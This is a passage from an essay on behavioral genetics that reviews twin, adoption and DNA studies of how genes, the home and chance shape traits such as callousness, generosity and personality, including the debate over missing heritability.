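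### Influences that C misses

An influence that almost nobody has experienced adds almost nothing to C, however strong it is. Byrnes gives the example of David Burns, a pioneer of cognitive behavioral therapy who claims to cure stubborn depression fairly reliably in a single two-hour conversation. A child who grew up with Burns might learn to manage emotions unusually well and so be less prone to depression for life. Twin studies can't test this, because hardly any twins have had such a parent. Nor can they test the effect of a new technology or a style of parenting that nobody has invented yet. They also can't measure the effect of something every family does, because it doesn't make families differ.

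C also leaves out influences that push siblings in opposite directions. Byrnes notes that some people say they are liberal because their parents were, and others because they rebelled against conservative parents. Suppose a fraction *p* of children move toward their parents' example, the rest move equally far away from it, and siblings make this choice independently. C will then include only (2*p* − 1)² of the home's influence, which is a quarter if three quarters of children move toward their parents' example and none if half do.

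If the tendency to copy or rebel is itself genetic, identical twins will react to their parents in the same way, and a twin study will count the result as genetic. The evidence on how often genes and upbringing interact is mixed. Byrnes cites a 2020 adoption study of schooling in which the influences of birth parents and adoptive parents added up, with no sign that one changed the effect of the other. But Dotterer, Vazquez and colleagues found that shared surroundings had a stronger influence on psychopathic traits among Finnish adults who remembered worse parenting (*Elucidating the role of negative parenting in the genetic v. environmental influences*, 2021).

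Other influences are real but temporary. One team tested the IQs of adoptive siblings at an average age of 8 and found a correlation of 0.33. Plomin and Kawakami report that ten years later the correlation was 0.02. These were the same children, so differences between samples can't explain the drop. An influence that later faded still affected how the child lived and treated other people at the time, so a C of zero in adults doesn't mean that the home never mattered.

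### Defaults and options

Byrnes's theory is that the home has a lasting influence on some things because it sets defaults and introduces options. Homes and their neighborhoods set defaults such as a regional accent, a religion or a party, which many people never bother to change. They also introduce options that a person might never otherwise come across. About one American in 100,000 lives in Churubusco, Indiana, but someone who grew up there is far more likely to live there as an adult, because they know what it's like and would find it easy to go back. In Byrnes's view, the parents have made living in Churubusco a realistic option, but they haven't made the child want to live there, and they don't determine what the child finds rewarding.

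On this theory, parents have little lasting influence on honesty because everyone discovers that they can be dishonest. An adult has had about 200,000 hours to try lying, showing off and being nice, and has kept doing whatever turned out to be appealing. Churubusco and needlework are different because a person can go through life without ever trying them.

Byrnes uses the same idea to explain a puzzle about birth order. Birth order has little effect on personality, yet in a survey of the online community Byrnes belongs to, 72 percent of respondents with exactly one sibling were the older sibling. Byrnes conjectures that younger children copy their older siblings, who usually have more conventional interests, so a younger child who would have loved an obscure community may never find it. If so, siblings with the same tastes could end up with different interests.

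The theory correctly predicts a C near zero for Honesty-Humility and a large C for religious affiliation. It doesn't explain as well why the home has a lasting influence on authoritarianism among older Norwegians, who had all spent decades finding out whether they liked obedience and convention. Byrnes could reply that authoritarianism is another default, but if every lasting influence of the home counts as a default, the theory no longer rules anything out.

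Educational attainment, meaning how many years of schooling a person completes, is a better test because it is an adult outcome with a large C. Some of the figures collected by Plomin and Kawakami are:

| Outcome | C |
|---|---|
| Years of schooling, 28 groups of twins | 0.31 |
| Taking the UK's university-preparation courses (A-levels) at 16 | 0.47 |
| A-level exam scores, science and mathematics subjects | 0.02 |
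| A-level exam scores, humanities | 0.11 |
| University grades, UK | Not significant |

Couples tend to have similar levels of education, which could inflate the twin estimate for years of schooling, but not the correlation between adoptive siblings, which was 0.37.

So the home strongly influenced whether British teenagers took A-levels, the path to university, but had little influence on how well they scored. This is roughly what Byrnes would predict, because most people decide about university while they still live with their parents, who may also offer to pay, and the decision is hard to undo later. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, since only students who chose A-levels have A-level scores, and they are probably more alike than teenagers in general.

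Across eight adoption studies, the correlation between adoptive parents' years of schooling and those of their adopted children was only 0.08. This fits less well with the explanation that parents pass on the idea of university mainly by example, because the adopted children of graduates should then be much more likely to go. Adoptive siblings must be alike because of something else they share, such as their school, their friends, their parents' hopes for them or each other's example.

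These figures support the part of the theory about defaults and options. They don't test the claim that parents can't change what their children find rewarding, because someone may go to university without enjoying study any more than a sibling who left school at 16.

### Can parents make a child less callous?

A better test of that claim is whether parents can change how much a child cares about other people. Many studies have found that harshly treated children are more callous, but callous parents may both treat their children harshly and pass on genes for callousness. Difficult children also provoke harsh treatment. A meta-analysis of 32 twin studies found that genes account for 23 percent of the variation in measures of the family environment, partly because children's inherited temperaments affect how people treat them.

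Because identical twins share their genes, genes can't explain the difference if one twin gets harsher treatment and is also more callous. In *Parenting Is an Environmental Predictor of Callous-Unemotional Traits and Aggression*, Waller, Hyde and colleagues (2018) compared 227 pairs of identical twins. They found that the twin who received harsher treatment was more aggressive and more callous, and the twin who received more warmth was less callous.

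Dotterer, Burt and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits*, studied 109 identical pairs from the same project, mostly in their teens. When mothers rated both their own harshness and the twins' callousness, the twin treated more harshly tended to be rated more callous, with a correlation of 0.35 between the differences. The correlation was 0.41 when mothers rated the harshness and fathers the callousness, which suggests that the link wasn't just due to mothers exaggerating on both questionnaires when annoyed with one twin. The twins' own ratings of their mothers' harshness gave less support, because differences in them were only weakly linked to differences in either parent's ratings of callousness, and neither link was statistically significant.

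We can roughly estimate how large this influence would be. A correlation of 0.35 means that harshness accounts for 0.35², or about 12 percent, of the differences in callousness within pairs. The twins' callousness scores correlated at 0.44, so E, the nonshared environment's share of the variation, was 0.56. Harshness would then account for 0.12 × 0.56, or about 7 percent, of all the variation in callousness. None of this would count toward C, because it comes from parents treating their twins differently, so parenting can affect callousness even where C is zero.

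The correlation doesn't show which came first, however. Parents may be harsher with one twin because that twin is already more callous. A British study addressed this by following 2,254 pairs of identical twins. Differences in how harshly parents disciplined the twins at 7 did not predict differences in callousness at 12 once the researchers allowed for how callous each twin had been to begin with. This study is the best test of the three because it was much larger and followed the twins over time.

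Adoption offers another way to separate parenting from genes. Researchers followed 561 American children whose adoptive parents took them home a few days after birth. They asked the biological mothers about serious antisocial behavior, such as crimes, and asked the adoptive mothers how callous the children were at 27 months. They also filmed some of the adoptive mothers tidying up with their children at 18 months and counted phrases such as "good job".

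Each extra standard deviation of antisocial behavior in the biological mother was associated with 0.16 of a standard deviation more callousness in the child. Each extra standard deviation of praise from the adoptive mother was associated with 0.19 less, even after the researchers allowed for how callous the child had been at 18 months. Praise, or the warmth that went with it, also seemed to cancel the inherited risk. The association between the biological mother's antisocial behavior and the child's callousness was 0.24 among children who got little praise, but 0.01 among those who got a lot.

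*Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* reports that an analysis of the same families found similar protection for children who had inherited a fearless temperament. Because the children were the same, this is not an independent replication. The three-minute tidying task also captured only a small sample of each parent's behavior.

The bigger problem is that the children were only 27 months old. The home's influence on how kind British children were had almost disappeared by age 7, and a mother's influence on callousness could fade just as quickly. Among the Finnish twins, whose average age was 37, Dotterer and colleagues found that memories of bad parenting correlated at 0.17 to 0.23 with manipulativeness, an erratic lifestyle and antisocial behavior, but at only about 0.05 with callousness. The callousness scale was short and memories of childhood are unreliable,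 but if harsh parents left most of their children callous for life, that correlation should have been higher.

Parents probably influence how callous their young children are, but the evidence that this influence lasts is weak within the ordinary range of homes. Byrnes's theory is still viable, but mostly because few researchers have followed the children into adulthood.

### Changing the home on purpose

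Many parenting programs try to change children's behavior by teaching parents to break what Hyde, Trentacosta and Bezek (2025), in *Annual Research Review*, call a coercive cycle. For example, a child in a shop demands candy, the parent refuses, the child screams and the parent gives in. The child learns that screaming works, and the parent learns that giving in brings peace. There is good evidence that several of these programs reduce antisocial behavior in general. Hyde and colleagues say callous children may be harder to help, possibly because punishment bothers them less.

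The most informative experiment on callousness gave children new homes. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project began in 2001 with 136 children in Romanian institutions, who were 22 months old on average. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how the researchers drew names from a hat to decide which children would go to foster families and which would stay. The foster parents received training and continuing support. Because the choice was random, neither the children's genes nor their earlier behavior can explain a consistent difference between the groups.

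*Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* reports that, at age 12, the two groups did not differ significantly in their average callousness scores, but the children who had not been given foster homes were 7.2 times as likely to score above the cut-off for high callousness. Both results can be true if foster care mainly helped the few children who would otherwise have become very callous. The 7.2 is very uncertain, though, because it probably depends on a small number of children, and the adults who rated them would have known what kind of care they had received. At 16, the children assigned to foster care were also less irritable, according to *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents with a History of Early Psychosocial Deprivation*.

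Another randomized trial tested a cheaper intervention, a six-week compassion course that combined mindfulness with cognitive behavior therapy. Teenagers in foster care who took the course rated themselves no less callous afterward than teenagers still on the waiting list.

In Bucharest, foster care reduced callousness more in boys than in girls. The benefit for boys seemed to depend on how well caregivers responded to their distress when the boys were 42 months old, not on how warm the caregivers were. This is hard to reconcile with the study of young identical twins, which linked warmth to lower callousness. Moving a child out of an institution may well reduce extreme callousness, but researchers don't yet know which part of a good home is responsible.

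## What makes identical twins raised together differ?

Even when identical twins grow up together, one may be noticeably kinder, angrier or more partisan than the other. The ACE model counts all such differences toward E, the nonshared environment, which is often the largest of its three shares of variance. E was 0.65 for Honesty-Humility, 0.68 for social dominance and 0.54 for strength of party attachment.

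E is a remainder that includes measurement error. Some of it may also come from experiences that researchers could identify, such as having a teacher who preferred one twin. The rest is chance, including chance in how a brain develops. The mixture matters for contingency because, if E were all measurement error, identical twins would really be alike and accidents would have little influence on what people want.

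### How much of it is measurement error?

Random errors weaken the correlation between twins' questionnaire scores, as they do in one-off money games. If a questionnaire's reliability is the share of the variance that reflects real differences between people, then:

measured rMZ = reliability × true rMZ

Suppose that a generosity questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80 and that identical twins' scores correlate at 0.45. The uncorrected E is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. The corrected figure is:

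true E = 1 − rMZ / reliability = 1 − 0.45 / 0.80 = 0.44

If fraternal twins correlate at 0.25, the same correction raises A from 0.40 to 0.50 and C from 0.05 to 0.06.

With an E of 0.44, identical twins still differ quite a lot. If generosity follows a bell curve, the average gap between them is √0.44, or about two thirds, of the average gap between two random people from the population.

Short questionnaires have lower reliability, so the correction is larger. With a reliability of 0.60, the true E in this example would be only 0.25, and with a reliability of 0.45 it would be zero. A large E from a scale with four or five questions may therefore be mostly measurement error.

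The result also depends on how researchers estimate reliability. Someone in a bad mood may answer every question negatively, so researchers who only check whether the answers agree with one another will mistake the mood for a real trait. If they retest the person a month later, they will count the mood as error. Retesting is therefore better for studying lasting motivations.

### The search for identifiable causes

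In a 1976 book about 850 sets of twins, John Loehlin and Robert Nichols concluded that the environment accounted for at least half of the variance in personality, but that the environmental influences on one twin were almost unrelated to those on the other (cited in Plomin, 2024, *Nonshared environment*).

In 1987, Plomin and Denise Daniels proposed a research program to identify these influences. Their candidates included birth order, the way siblings treat each other, differences in how parents treat them, and friends and teachers outside the home. Researchers have to take three steps to show that one of these matters. If the candidate is strict parenting, they first check that parents really are stricter with one child than with another. Then they check that the children who get stricter treatment behave differently from their siblings. Finally, they rule out genes as the explanation,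 because a mother may be stricter with one daughter who was born more defiant. They can do this last step by comparing identical twins.

In 2000, Turkheimer and Mary Waldron reviewed 43 studies that had measured differences in siblings' surroundings and related them to differences in how the siblings turned out. The measures covered parents, peers, teachers, relationships between siblings, and birth order. Turkheimer reports that in the typical study, the measured differences explained less than 2 percent of the variance, while the nonshared environment as a whole accounted for 50 percent or more. A ten-year study of 700 families, designed to find nonshared influences, had much the same result.

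Poor measurement of the environment could hide part of its effect. If only half of the variance in a measure of parenting reflected real differences in parenting, correcting for this would raise the 2 percent to 4 percent, which is still a small part of E.

Even the small effects may be exaggerated. Plomin notes that the studies that succeed at the third step usually ask one person, typically a parent, about both the parenting and the child's behavior. The effects disappear when different people rate the two or when researchers measure the behavior later. The link between harsh parenting and callousness in identical twins was also clearest when researchers measured both at the same time, and it disappeared in the large British study that followed twins from age 7 to 12.

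A more recent analysis followed about 4,000 pairs of twins from preschool to adulthood and combined many measures instead of testing them one by one. Parents' ratings of the twins' surroundings throughout childhood and adolescence together predicted 0.2 percent of the nonshared variance in the behavior problems that the twins reported at 21. Much of this research concerns behavior problems and mental illness, so kindness or vengefulness may have causes that are easier to identify, but nobody seems to have found them.

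Dramatic events don't account for the remaining differences either. Kenneth Kendler and Lisa Halberstadt interviewed pairs of adult identical twins in which only one twin had ever had major depression, expecting to find events that had sent the twins' lives in different directions. Only one pair attributed the difference to a single event, a motorcycle accident in adolescence. An accident can change a person completely, but accidents that do are too rare to explain much of the variation in a population.

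These findings give a rough breakdown of the E of 0.55 in the generosity example:

| Part of E | Share of the variance in scores | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.20 | Assumed reliability of 0.80 |
| Differences in experience that researchers have measured | Up to about 0.02 | Typical result of 43 studies |
| Everything else | About 0.33 | What remains |

### The gloomy prospect

Plomin and Daniels considered whether siblings differ because of accidents, illnesses and other chance events. They called this possibility a "gloomy prospect" because it would be a dead end for research, and recommended looking for systematic causes first. After the review of 43 studies, Turkheimer wrote that "the gloomy prospect is true".

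Plomin and Daniels had hoped to explain E by events that only one sibling experiences, such as a broken leg. But an event that both siblings experience, such as their parents' divorce, can also make them less alike. Turkheimer thinks E comes from the unsystematic effects of all kinds of events, shared or not, and from the equally unsystematic ways people encounter them.

Suppose that half of all children change schools at age 10. Half of the movers become bolder by half a standard deviation, and the other half become more timid by the same amount, for reasons unrelated to their genes or their families. Changing schools then produces 0.5 × 0.5², or one eighth, of the variance in boldness. But a study that compares the average boldness of movers and other children will find no effect, because the two averages are the same.

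If the effect of each event also depends on what came before it, studies will keep finding small correlations that change from one sample to the next. Turkheimer thinks much of social science looks like this. In an interview, *The Unbearable Incoherence of Heritability*, he says researchers can detect the combined effect of people's experiences but can't break it down into the effects of particular ones.

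Plomin has come to take the gloomy prospect seriously too. By "random" he means unpredictable, so every difference could still have a cause. He also considers a less gloomy alternative, in which E is the sum of thousands of tiny influences, as the genetic share of most traits is. Phones and wearable devices might eventually record enough of daily life for researchers to find these influences. But geneticists know that everything they are looking for is somewhere in the genome, whereas nobody has a list of all the experiences that might matter. The effects of experiences also may not add up the way most genetic effects do.

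Three decades of failure to find the causes show that the obvious candidates explain very little, though not that the causes are unpredictable. For a parent who wants to raise a kind child, it therefore makes little practical difference today whether the remaining causes are random or only undiscovered.

### Clones in matching tanks

Some of the differences may not come from experience. Biologists can raise animals in nearly identical conditions, which nobody can do with children. The Amazon molly is an all-female fish whose offspring are clones of their mother. *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions* (Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf, 2017) reports an experiment on newborn mollies from seven mothers, all from one brood. The newborns were kept in matching tanks with the same food and almost the same temperature. Some lived alone from birth,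 behind sponge dividers that let water through but blocked their view of other fish. Others spent their first 7 or 28 days in a group of four before living alone. At seven weeks, the researchers put each of the 94 surviving fish in an empty circular tank on four separate days and measured how far it swam in five minutes.

About 30 percent of the variation in how far the isolated fish swam came from some fish reliably swimming farther than others. If lasting differences came only from genes and surroundings, these fish should not have differed consistently. Fish raised with company differed from one another about as much as the isolated fish did. The clones also varied about as much as genetically diverse fish of a closely related species.

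The tanks were matched but not identical. One fish might have found food slightly sooner, and a small advantage can grow if early success makes a fish more active. Bierbach and colleagues could not rule this out. But experience after birth is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in a later experiment the fish already differed in swimming speed on their first day of life, and these differences predicted how fast they swam 10 weeks later. *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish* concludes that processes before birth may start the differences, though behavior can still change afterward.

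In *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) tested whether danger would make clonal mollies more or less alike. They filmed 107 mollies for 12 hours a day during the fish's first four weeks. Some lived in water that also flowed through a predatory fish's tank, so they could smell the predator. The smell changed the mollies' average behavior, but individual differences remained just as large.

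Part of what looks like pure chance in these fish may come from their mothers. Gallagher and colleagues found that a fish's mother strongly affected how fast it swam, even though the mothers were clones from the same conditions. The mother had no such effect on how much time the fish spent near shelter. In a human twin study, a maternal influence that affected both twins alike would count toward C. Experiments on mice, however, provide evidence against such an influence. When biologists split mouse embryos to make identical twins, the twins were equally similar whether they developed in the same womb or in different ones.

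Small differences can also grow among mice. In 2013, Julia Freund and colleagues published an experiment in which genetically identical female mice lived together for three months in one large enclosure full of things to explore. According to *Behavior Testing in Rodents*, by the end of the experiment the mice differed more in how much they explored. A later team used radio tags to track 38 mice in the same kind of enclosure for 12 weeks. Some kept roaming widely while others gradually roamed less, according to *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice*.

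The mice shared an enclosure but had different experiences in it. One might have found a good sleeping place early, and another might have lost a fight. Because the mice lived in a group, the experiment can't separate chance in development from their effects on one another, which is why Bierbach and colleagues isolated some of their fish. The surroundings clearly had some effect. *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* reports that mice from enriched housing varied more in how they explored than mice from ordinary cages, but not in how far they moved.

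The animal experiments show that lasting differences in behavior can arise without genetic differences or any experience that researchers can identify. The same may happen between training runs of an AI model that differ only in random variation. But swimming speed and exploration are very different from kindness or cruelty, and the experiments can't show how much of E in humans has the same origin. Two possible sources in humans are mutations after an embryo splits and DNA methylation, a chemical marking that affects how active genes are. Identical twins differ by an average of five mutations from early development, and their methylation correlates at only 0.14 on average across hundreds of thousands of sites on the genome. Neither source has yet explained much of why twins behave differently.

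### Which differences last?

If one twin is more generous than the other for life, their motivations are more contingent than if the difference reverses from month to month. Researchers test the same twins repeatedly to find out which is more common. In adults, the nonshared influences on personality, which make identical twins raised together differ, correlate at about 0.50 with the nonshared influences five years later. Plomin takes this to mean that these influences contribute equally to stability and change.

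Measurement error probably makes the differences between twins look less stable than they are, because errors don't carry over from one test to the next. In the generosity example, E is 0.55, of which 0.20 is error and 0.35 is real. If the correlation of 0.50 applies to all of E, the part that lasts five years is 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275. The real differences would then correlate at 0.275 / 0.35, or about 0.79, over five years, so most of the real gap would remain.

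How the correlation changes over longer periods depends on why it is below 1. If it falls by the same proportion every five years, it will be 0.79⁴, or about 0.39, after twenty years. If some differences are permanent and the others fade quickly, it will stay near 0.79. Two tests five years apart can't distinguish these possibilities, but tests at several ages could.

How long nonshared influences last also varies with the trait and with age. In one study, the nonshared environment accounted for 59 percent of the change in depression between ages 28 and 38, but only 17 percent of the continuity. Among young British children, nonshared influences on prosocial behavior contributed mainly to change. Differences in sociability between adult twins may therefore last much longer than differences in willingness to share between 4-year-old twins.

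### Does the nonshared share measure free will?

Turkheimer interpreted E more hopefully in *Genetics and human agency* (2011), proposing that the "nonshared environment, in a phrase, is free will" (quoted in Morris, 2025, *Behavioral Genetics and Human Agency*). On this view, genes and upbringing limit what a person can become, and E measures the freedom that remains. Identical twins differ very little in height but more in weight, which fits the common belief that people have more control over their weight than their height. The psychologist Kathryn Paige Harden defends a weaker version, in which E is only an upper limit on agency, because random variation in development also makes twins differ.

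Morris objects that much of E is luck. If lightning strikes one twin and damages her memory, the difference between the twins counts toward E, but she didn't choose it. The proposal also ranks traits in an implausible order. Turkheimer put E at 0.5 for sexual orientation and 0.4 for criminality, which would imply that people have more control over whom they find attractive than over whether they break the law. Morris points out that the 0.4 was for antisocial behavior in general. The figure for criminality alone was 0.25, which makes the ranking even less plausible.

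Morris adds that a share of the variance in a population doesn't measure how much control any one person has. That share also changes with the population and with age. In a study of more than 10,000 pairs of British twins, the share of variance in intelligence attributed to the nonshared environment rose by 28 percentage points between the ages of 2 and 16. That rise is unlikely to mean that the children gained that much control over their intelligence.

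The geneticist Peter Visscher found these objections convincing, though he says he is no expert on free will. Turkheimer had accused him of using eugenic language in a 2022 blog post. *In Defence of Behavioral Genetics* (Visscher, 2026) reports that Turkheimer and Harden both declined to write a reply.

The proposal also fails when twins freely make the same choice. Suppose two identical twins each think carefully about poverty and decide to give away a tenth of their income. Their agreement makes E smaller, although both chose freely. After correction for measurement error, E measures contingency, in the sense of how differently people with the same genes and the same home turn out. It doesn't show whether those people, or anyone else, controlled the outcome.

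### Contingent, with no lever

Identical twins who grow up together are the closest thing researchers have to running one person's life twice. Suppose one twin is vengeful and the other forgiving. The vengeful twin could probably have been forgiving if a few cells had divided differently or if she had met other people at the right moment. But her parents could not have deliberately made her forgiving, because they had no way to know which changes would help. Similarly, if changing schools makes some children bolder and others more timid, it does not give parents a reliable way to make their child bolder.

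A large E doesn't rule out some other way of deliberately changing a trait. Plomin points out that a treatment need not reverse the original cause of a problem. Teaching mindfulness to every child might prevent some depression even if the events that trigger it are random. Similarly, the smell of a predator changed the average behavior of the clonal mollies, although nobody could have arranged for a particular fish to be faster than its sisters. The size of E can't show whether kindness or vengefulness can be changed in this way. To find out, researchers would have to intervene and check whether people's motives shift in the predicted direction.

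## How far can the heritability figures be trusted?

Most heritability figures for generosity, callousness and political attitudes come from comparing twins. Geneticists can now also estimate heritability from people's DNA, and they nearly always get a lower number. In *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*, the geneticist Alexander Gusev gives the example of behavior problems, which twin studies estimate to be 58 percent heritable and DNA studies 6 percent. Researchers call this gap missing heritability.

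| Trait | From twins or other relatives | From common DNA variants |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 70–80% | 45% |
| Behavior problems | 58% | 6% |
| Personality | 30–60% | 5–15% |

The personality figures are from *Personality Genomics* and the others are from Gusev. If the DNA figures are more accurate, genes may influence people's motives much less than twin studies suggest.

### How each method gets its number

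The twin method estimates heritability from the difference between the identical and fraternal twin correlations, so its estimates include the effects of every kind of gene variant, but also anything else that makes identical twins more alike than fraternal twins.

DNA studies usually start with a genome-wide association study, which tests millions of variants one by one for an association with a trait. To estimate heritability, researchers then compare people who aren't closely related. By chance, some pairs share slightly more DNA than others. If those pairs also tend to have slightly more similar scores, researchers can use the strength of this tendency to estimate how much of the trait's variance is associated with the measured variants. The people in each pair didn't grow up together, so similar treatment by the same parents can't explain the result. But the standard method misses variants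 that the test doesn't read, and it assumes that the effects of variants add together.

In *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality*, the largest study of personality so far, Schwaba and colleagues (2026) combined data on up to 1.14 million people. They found that common variants explained 4.8 to 9.3 percent of the variance in the Big Five, the five broad traits that psychologists use most. On questionnaires with typical reliability, the range was 9.3 to 13.3 percent. One of the five, agreeableness, covers compassion, respect and trust, and is the closest of them to kindness.

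### Rare variants

Standard DNA tests mainly read common variants, those found in at least 1 percent of a population's copies of a given stretch of DNA. Rarer variants could account for some of the missing heritability. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*. They estimated the heritability of traits from the whole genome sequences of 347,630 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, covering about 40 million variants, some as rare as one copy in 10,000. They also estimated the heritability of the same traits from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the study.

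Across 34 traits, the sequences accounted for 88 percent of the heritability estimated from relatives, with common variants contributing 68 points and rare ones 20. Some of the results were:

| Trait | From sequences | From relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Educational qualifications | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Neuroticism | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Number of children | 0.08 | 0.15 |

*The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* says both sides think this study has settled the debate, but they disagree about the answer. Defenders of high heritability can point out that DNA now accounts for most of the resemblance between relatives that researchers had attributed to additive genetic effects. Skeptics can answer that the relatives were not twins, and that the heritability estimates from those relatives were often low to begin with. In *The missing heritability question is now (mostly)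 answered*, Gusev notes that this study and two others, which used different methods, all put additive heritability at about 30 percent on average.

Neuroticism, a tendency toward anxiety and low mood, is the only personality trait of the 34. In a large study of twins' families that Byrnes cites, identical twins correlated at 0.42 to 0.49 on neuroticism and other siblings at only 0.07 to 0.14. Doubling the siblings' correlations gives a heritability of 0.14 to 0.28, roughly in line with the 0.19 from strangers' DNA sequences and the 0.21 from British relatives. Only the identical twins' correlations imply a higher figure. Rare variants can't explain that gap, because brothers and sisters share those too.

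Even rarer variants could add a little to the DNA figures. But rare variants can hold most of the genetic influence on a trait only if natural selection acts strongly against the variants that affect it, and *Is missing heritability actually missing?* argues that selection on variants for brain-related traits is far too weak for that. Something must make identical twins unusually alike, and it could be their surroundings or their genes.

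### Do people treat identical twins more alike?

Byrnes points out that critics often misread the twin method's assumption about equal treatment. The assumption fails if people treat identical twins alike because they know the twins are identical. Two identical sisters who are both defiant by temperament may both get strict treatment, but the assumption still holds because their genes led to the treatment. An adoption study would also count the effects of that treatment as genetic.

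Some parents are wrong about whether their twins are identical or fraternal, which lets researchers test the assumption. If parents' beliefs affected how alike twins become, identical twins whose parents thought they were fraternal would be less alike than other identical twins. Turkheimer, whom Byrnes quotes, concludes that such tests generally support the assumption as reasonable, though he recommends some skepticism. The test covers only the effect of parents' beliefs. Identical twins may still become more alike because teachers and friends confuse them or because they copy each other.

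Criminologists have argued especially heatedly about this assumption. In 2014, Callie Burt and Ronald Simons called for an end to heritability studies of crime, partly because they thought it was false. J. C. Barnes, John Paul Wright and colleagues replied that critics had been making the same objection for forty years, that researchers had tested the assumption many times, and that violations of the assumptions did not invalidate twin research.

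How much a violation matters depends on its size. Suppose that being identical adds an amount *x* to the correlation between identical twins, for reasons other than genes. The usual formulas then give:

estimated A = A + 2x

estimated C = C − x

In the generosity example, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.25, the formulas gave A = 0.40 and C = 0.05. If *x* is 0.10, the true values are A = 0.20 and C = 0.15. So a fairly small extra similarity would double the heritability estimate and hide most of the shared environment's effect.

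Gusev describes several studies that dropped the assumption that identical twins' surroundings are no more similar than fraternal twins', and added data on other relatives. In 1979, Robert Cloninger and colleagues reanalyzed American IQ data on twins, adoptees, parents and spouses. Heritability was 56 percent using the twins alone and 33 percent using all the relatives, with another 27 percent attributed to what parents pass on culturally. In 2023, Paul Bingley and colleagues studied years of schooling in Denmark using twins, their spouses and their children. Without the assumption, heritability fell from 41 percent to 10 percent, and the share attributed to the shared environment rose to 49 percent. For earnings, income and assets, heritability fell from 42–60 percent to 13–17 percent.

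Bingley and colleagues instead had to assume that a child shares as much of their surroundings with the parent's twin as with that twin's spouse. This could be wrong too, since people may be closer to an aunt by blood than to an aunt by marriage. Other models that Gusev reviews put the heritability of schooling as high as 51 percent. Gusev complains that researchers can get almost any answer by choosing which assumptions to keep.

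Byrnes replies that measured differences in how parents treat siblings barely predict how the siblings turn out, so treating identical twins more similarly shouldn't make them much more alike. This is a good defense for adult personality, where adoptive siblings hardly resemble each other. In the generosity example, *x* = 0.10 requires a C of 0.15, which adoption studies of personality don't usually find. But some of that 0.15 could come from influences that only twins share, which adoption studies would miss.

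The defense is much weaker for schooling and income, which the home clearly affects. Gusev's most striking examples are of this kind, so they cast more doubt on the twin-study figures for political attitudes, which also seem to depend on the home, than on those for honesty or callousness.

### Parents' genes and the home

DNA estimates can also be too high. A mother's genes might make her more likely to fill the house with books. Her children inherit half of her variants and also grow up with the books, so a study of unrelated people may attribute the effect of the books to the children's own genes. Differences between groups can cause a similar error. In Turkheimer's example, a study of Asian and European immigrants to the United States would find genetic variants associated with using chopsticks, even though the difference is cultural.

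Researchers can largely avoid both errors by comparing siblings, because chance determines which of a parent's variants each child inherits. They can also control for the parents' DNA instead. Byrnes quotes results for polygenic scores, which add up the estimated effects of a person's variants to predict a trait. A score for schooling explained 13 percent of the variance among unrelated people, but 3 percent after researchers controlled for the parents' DNA. For height, the figure fell only from 34 to 28 percent.

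Personality resembles height in this respect. Schwaba and colleagues analyzed within-family data from up to 50,725 people and found that the shared home had little effect on the genetic results. *Personality Genomics* reports that the confounding is greater for depressive symptoms and for externalizing behavior, a group of traits that includes rule-breaking and poor self-control. Agreeableness was less consistent across groups, such as regions or age groups, than the other Big Five traits, with an average genetic correlation of 0.72 compared with 0.90 for the others. Which genetic variants are associated with agreeableness may therefore depend partly on what the people around you consider kind.

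In the Live Science article *1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five*, Michel Nivard, one of Schwaba's coauthors, said the team had basically ruled out any simple social process by which parents directly influence personality. That goes too far, because the method can detect parental influence only when it is correlated with the same variants that affect the child's personality. If warm parents made their children kinder, but had no more of the variants for kindness than cold parents, the study would not detect their influence.

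The effects that parents' genes have on children through the home don't explain why twin estimates of heritability are so high. Identical and fraternal twins both live with their parents, so these effects make both kinds of twins more alike, and the twin formulas count them as shared environment (C).

### When the effects of genes don't add up

Suppose that identical twins correlate at 0.45 on a measure of spite and fraternal twins at 0.15. The usual formulas give:

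A = 2 × (0.45 − 0.15) = 0.60

C = 2 × 0.15 − 0.45 = −0.15

E = 1 − 0.45 = 0.55

The negative C is impossible, and so is an A of 0.60, because genes can't make identical twins more alike than they are.

Researchers often avoid the problem by not letting C fall below zero. Their software then finds the value of A that best fits both correlations. If it weights them equally, the result is A = 0.42, C = 0.00 and E = 0.58. These values look ordinary, but the model predicts a fraternal correlation of 0.21, and the actual correlation was 0.15. Byrnes criticizes a well-known 1992 study of divorce for reporting shared environment as zero in this way without mentioning non-additive effects.

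A model that replaces C with the non-additive term, D, fits both correlations exactly. Fraternal twins have about a quarter of D in common, so:

rMZ = A + D

rDZ = A/2 + D/4

The solution is A = 0.15 and D = 0.30. Genes account for 0.45 of the variance in total, but a DNA study that assumes additive effects would find at most 0.15. Byrnes thinks this is the main reason so much heritability is missing for personality.

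Non-additive effects are likely when people can reach the same outcome by different routes. Byrnes suggests that doctors diagnose antisocial personality disorder both in people who are easily enraged and in people who are hard to arouse. A genetic variant that makes people more excitable could then raise the risk of a diagnosis in the first group and lower it in the second.

The same two correlations also fit an explanation without any interaction between genes. If C and D are both zero, and being identical adds 0.15 to the resemblance, then A is 0.30:

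| Explanation | Additive | Non-additive | Effect of being identical | Total genetic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes interact | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Identical twins have more similar surroundings | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Both calculations assume that C is zero. Twin data alone can't confirm this, because a positive C raises the fraternal correlation relative to the identical one and non-additive effects lower it, so the two can offset each other. Data on adoptive siblings can test the assumption, because gene interactions don't affect their correlation. If adoptive siblings correlated at 0.05, the first calculation would instead give A = 0 and D = 0.40.

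Identical twins raised by different parents could help decide between the two explanations. Their personality scores correlate at about 0.45, which favors a large genetic share. But such twins are rare, and some had met before researchers tested them.

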